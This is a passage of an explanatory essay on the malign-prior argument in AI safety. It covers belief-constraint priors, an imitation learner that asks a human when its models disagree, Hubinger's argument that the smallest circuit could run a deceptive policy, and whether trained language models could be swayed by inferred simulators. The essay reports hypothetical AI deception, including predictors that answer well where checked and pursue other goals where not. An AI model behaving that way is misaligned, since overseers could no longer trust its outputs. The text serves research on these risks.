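- Her whole state contains roughly a known amount of information, and changes by roughly a known amount each second.

The fourth constraint is needed because a perfectly consistent reasoner would know every mathematical consequence of its beliefs. Maria may know the definition of π without knowing its trillionth digit. The prior therefore has to let her hold different beliefs about two expressions for the same number.

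The user could also describe herself directly. In Leake's example, she types that she will repeat some text word for word if the chatbot asks her to, and tags this as a claim with a probability of 90%. The chatbot then adds the claim to its constraints.

A prior of this kind seems safer than a prior over programs because a list of someone's beliefs about physics doesn't run a universe in which attackers could evolve. But its safety depends on how the constraints pull beliefs towards consistency. One way is to consider all consistent rules of inference and give more weight to simpler ones. Leake worried that this might just bring back a prior over programs "with extra steps", since a set of inference rules can carry out computations.

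Leake presented the mathematics as a sketch and didn't know how to combine several conflicting constraints. The chatbot also has to infer from the user's beliefs what she would write after long reflection. If it used an ordinary simplicity prior for that step, attackers could again exploit it.

### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

Designers who can't remove every malign hypothesis could limit what the remaining ones can do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that imitates a person and asks her to choose the action whenever it isn't sure what she would do.

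The AI starts with a countable set of models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights when it sees her act. At each step it works as follows:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The designers choose the number α.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
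4. It chooses each action with that probability, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person.

Suppose two models remain. One gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the other gives them 30% and 70%. The minimums for the two actions are 30% and 40%, which add up to 70%, so the AI asks the person the remaining 30% of the time.

This rule deals with Christiano's worry about decisions without feedback. As long as the AI keeps the true model, the probability that it takes an action without asking is never higher than the probability the true model gives that action. So a malign model can make the AI ask for help more often, but it can't make the AI do something on its own that the person would never do. When the AI asks, the answer counts as evidence against the models that predicted something else.

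Cohen and colleagues tested the rule on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. She specifies four features of each restaurant, and a client leaves if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The AI had about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps didn't require a recommendation, and it consulted her on roughly 4% of those that did. The models included the true one and no deliberately deceptive ones.

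The main guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true model. The probability that the AI always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. There is also a finite limit on the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so the AI asks less and less often. If A is the number of possible actions, the limit is

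A × (24/w + 12) / α^3

With two actions and the same values of w and α, this comes to about 5 × 10^34, so in the worst case the guarantee would allow the AI to ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait. The travel agent example shows that the rule can do much better than this. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness. They suggest having the AI watch the person for a while before it starts to act, which would usually increase the true model's weight.

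They also prove that events that would be very unlikely if the person always acted remain unlikely when the AI acts. If the AI asks with probability θ in a single step, its total probability of taking any given action is at most 1 + θ times the person's. These factors multiply over successive steps, so if θ is 10% for 100 steps, some sequence of actions could in principle become 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely. The general guarantee is therefore weak, and may be useful only when the person's own probability of causing the event is extremely small.

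The theorems need the true model to be in the AI's set. Cohen and colleagues admit this is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person will be exactly right. The designers also have to choose α well, which means estimating w. The results about events require the world to respond to an action the same way whether the AI or the person chose it, and the person has to be available throughout.

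For acausal attacks, the choice of α again depends on the missing bit counts. If malign models start 30 bits ahead, the true model has about a billionth of their weight. The designers would need an α of about 10^−12 to give the true model a 99.9% chance of remaining in the set, and the limit on questions would grow enormously. If malign models started 500 bits ahead, the rule would be useless in practice unless early observations removed most of that lead. Observations would not reduce the lead of a simulation that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

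The rule also needs fast models. Cohen and colleagues suggest using only programs whose running time grows no faster than the length of the history, which makes the AI computable. This limit excludes many slow simulations of whole universes, but also any true model of the person that runs too slowly.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Training a neural network, like weighting a list of programs, searches for something that has made good predictions in the past. Christiano's 2018 post *Open question* describes the danger that this search will find a "daemon", an agent that predicts well because it benefits from doing so. If conditions changed, the agent might give misleading predictions to further its own goals. Christiano didn't know whether this was a real problem, and asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain such an agent. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations,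 so the smallest one has little room for unnecessary reasoning.

There is some reason to expect small circuits to be safe. An agent that behaves well only during training has to keep working out whether training is over. An honest predictor can skip that calculation and use the saved operations for something else.

Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that this reasoning doesn't give a general guarantee. He assumed that, for some varied set of tasks, the smallest adequate circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it, and that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. He then combined the tasks into one large task, in which the circuit receives one of the originals at random. Its expected score on the large task is its average score on the originals, so it is still the smallest circuit that reaches the required score. It will therefore be deceptive whenever it receives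 a task on which the search finds a deceptive policy.

The circuit is small because searching for policies takes fewer operations than storing them all. If a general learning procedure takes a billion operations and each stored policy takes a thousand, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than a million tasks. But the circuit only has to search for policies that score well, so the policies it finds need not be small or honest.

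One reader questioned whether the fastest way to solve real tasks would involve a search, since a circuit could identify the task and apply good rules directly. Hubinger replied that a table of answers becomes impractical if there are enough tasks, and gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Another reader pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property of a policy. So although the mathematics is correct, it gives no additional reason to believe that learned search produces deceptive policies.

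Another counterexample involves a circuit trained to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit may have to contain a model of the opponent. If the opponent knows which games are for training, it can play them in a way that teaches the circuit a bad strategy for the later games.

Both examples show that a limit on computation need not keep agents with other goals out of a predictor, though neither is an acausal attack. In Hubinger's, the network itself runs the deceptive policy, and in the other, the opponent supplies the moves that the circuit learns from. It is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks, because training doesn't look for the smallest circuit. The size of a network is usually fixed in advance, and training adjusts its internal numbers, often with some preference for smaller values.

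### Trained models

In a 2022 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner accepted that the universal prior is malign but wrote in its title that "It's not a big deal". There are good reasons to think the problem is small in practice. A trained network doesn't have a separate component that works out which of all possible universes it is in and then acts on the answer. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection thought that only such a component would be naive enough for the attack to work. An AI that developed out of a language model could consider the idea that simulators were trying to influence it and decide to ignore them, as people do.

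That last step requires the AI to have a good decision procedure and fixed values. An AI that understood the argument but was still learning whom to serve could have the same difficulty as Kosoy's value learner.

Cleo Nardo described a way for the attack to affect a language model without any simulated universes. Alice finds a box with a red button and asks a model whether the box makes ice cream. The model might have learned to answer such questions by estimating what an ideal predictor would say. If it believes that agents in other worlds would manipulate the ideal predictor into saying yes, it will raise its own probability of yes. This can happen without the model simulating those agents, as long as it has read Christiano's argument and believes it.

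This is possible, but only if training produced a model that, unusually, tries to predict what an idealised machine would conclude. A model that learned to answer from ordinary evidence about boxes would not need to do this. The universal prior is also a very inefficient way to answer everyday questions, so it is hard to see why training would lead a model to imitate it.

Christiano took the practical risk more seriously. He thought a neural network, like the universal prior, starts with a prior that doesn't match our beliefs, so the best predictor it can find may be an agent that reasons about how people use language. Such an agent might answer well where people can check its answers and pursue other goals where they can't. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this would cause trouble in practice, but was unsure how serious it would be. The agent would be part of the network, so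 this is again a risk from learned goals more than from civilisations elsewhere.

No experiment in this literature shows an acausal attack on a trained model. The posts in *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, contain arguments, estimates and one conditional proof about circuits. The most recent post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, is from April 2025 and also reports no test.

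A convincing test would be difficult to design. Researchers could tell a model that simulators will reward a certain answer and see whether its prediction changes, but the prompt would then be influencing the model directly. To observe an acausal attack, they would have to find a model that inferred what distant agents wanted without being told, and then show that this inference changed its answer. They could look for such reasoning in the model's written working or its internal calculations. If they found it, they would still need to separate the effect of the inferred agents from the effect of stories about simulators in the training data.
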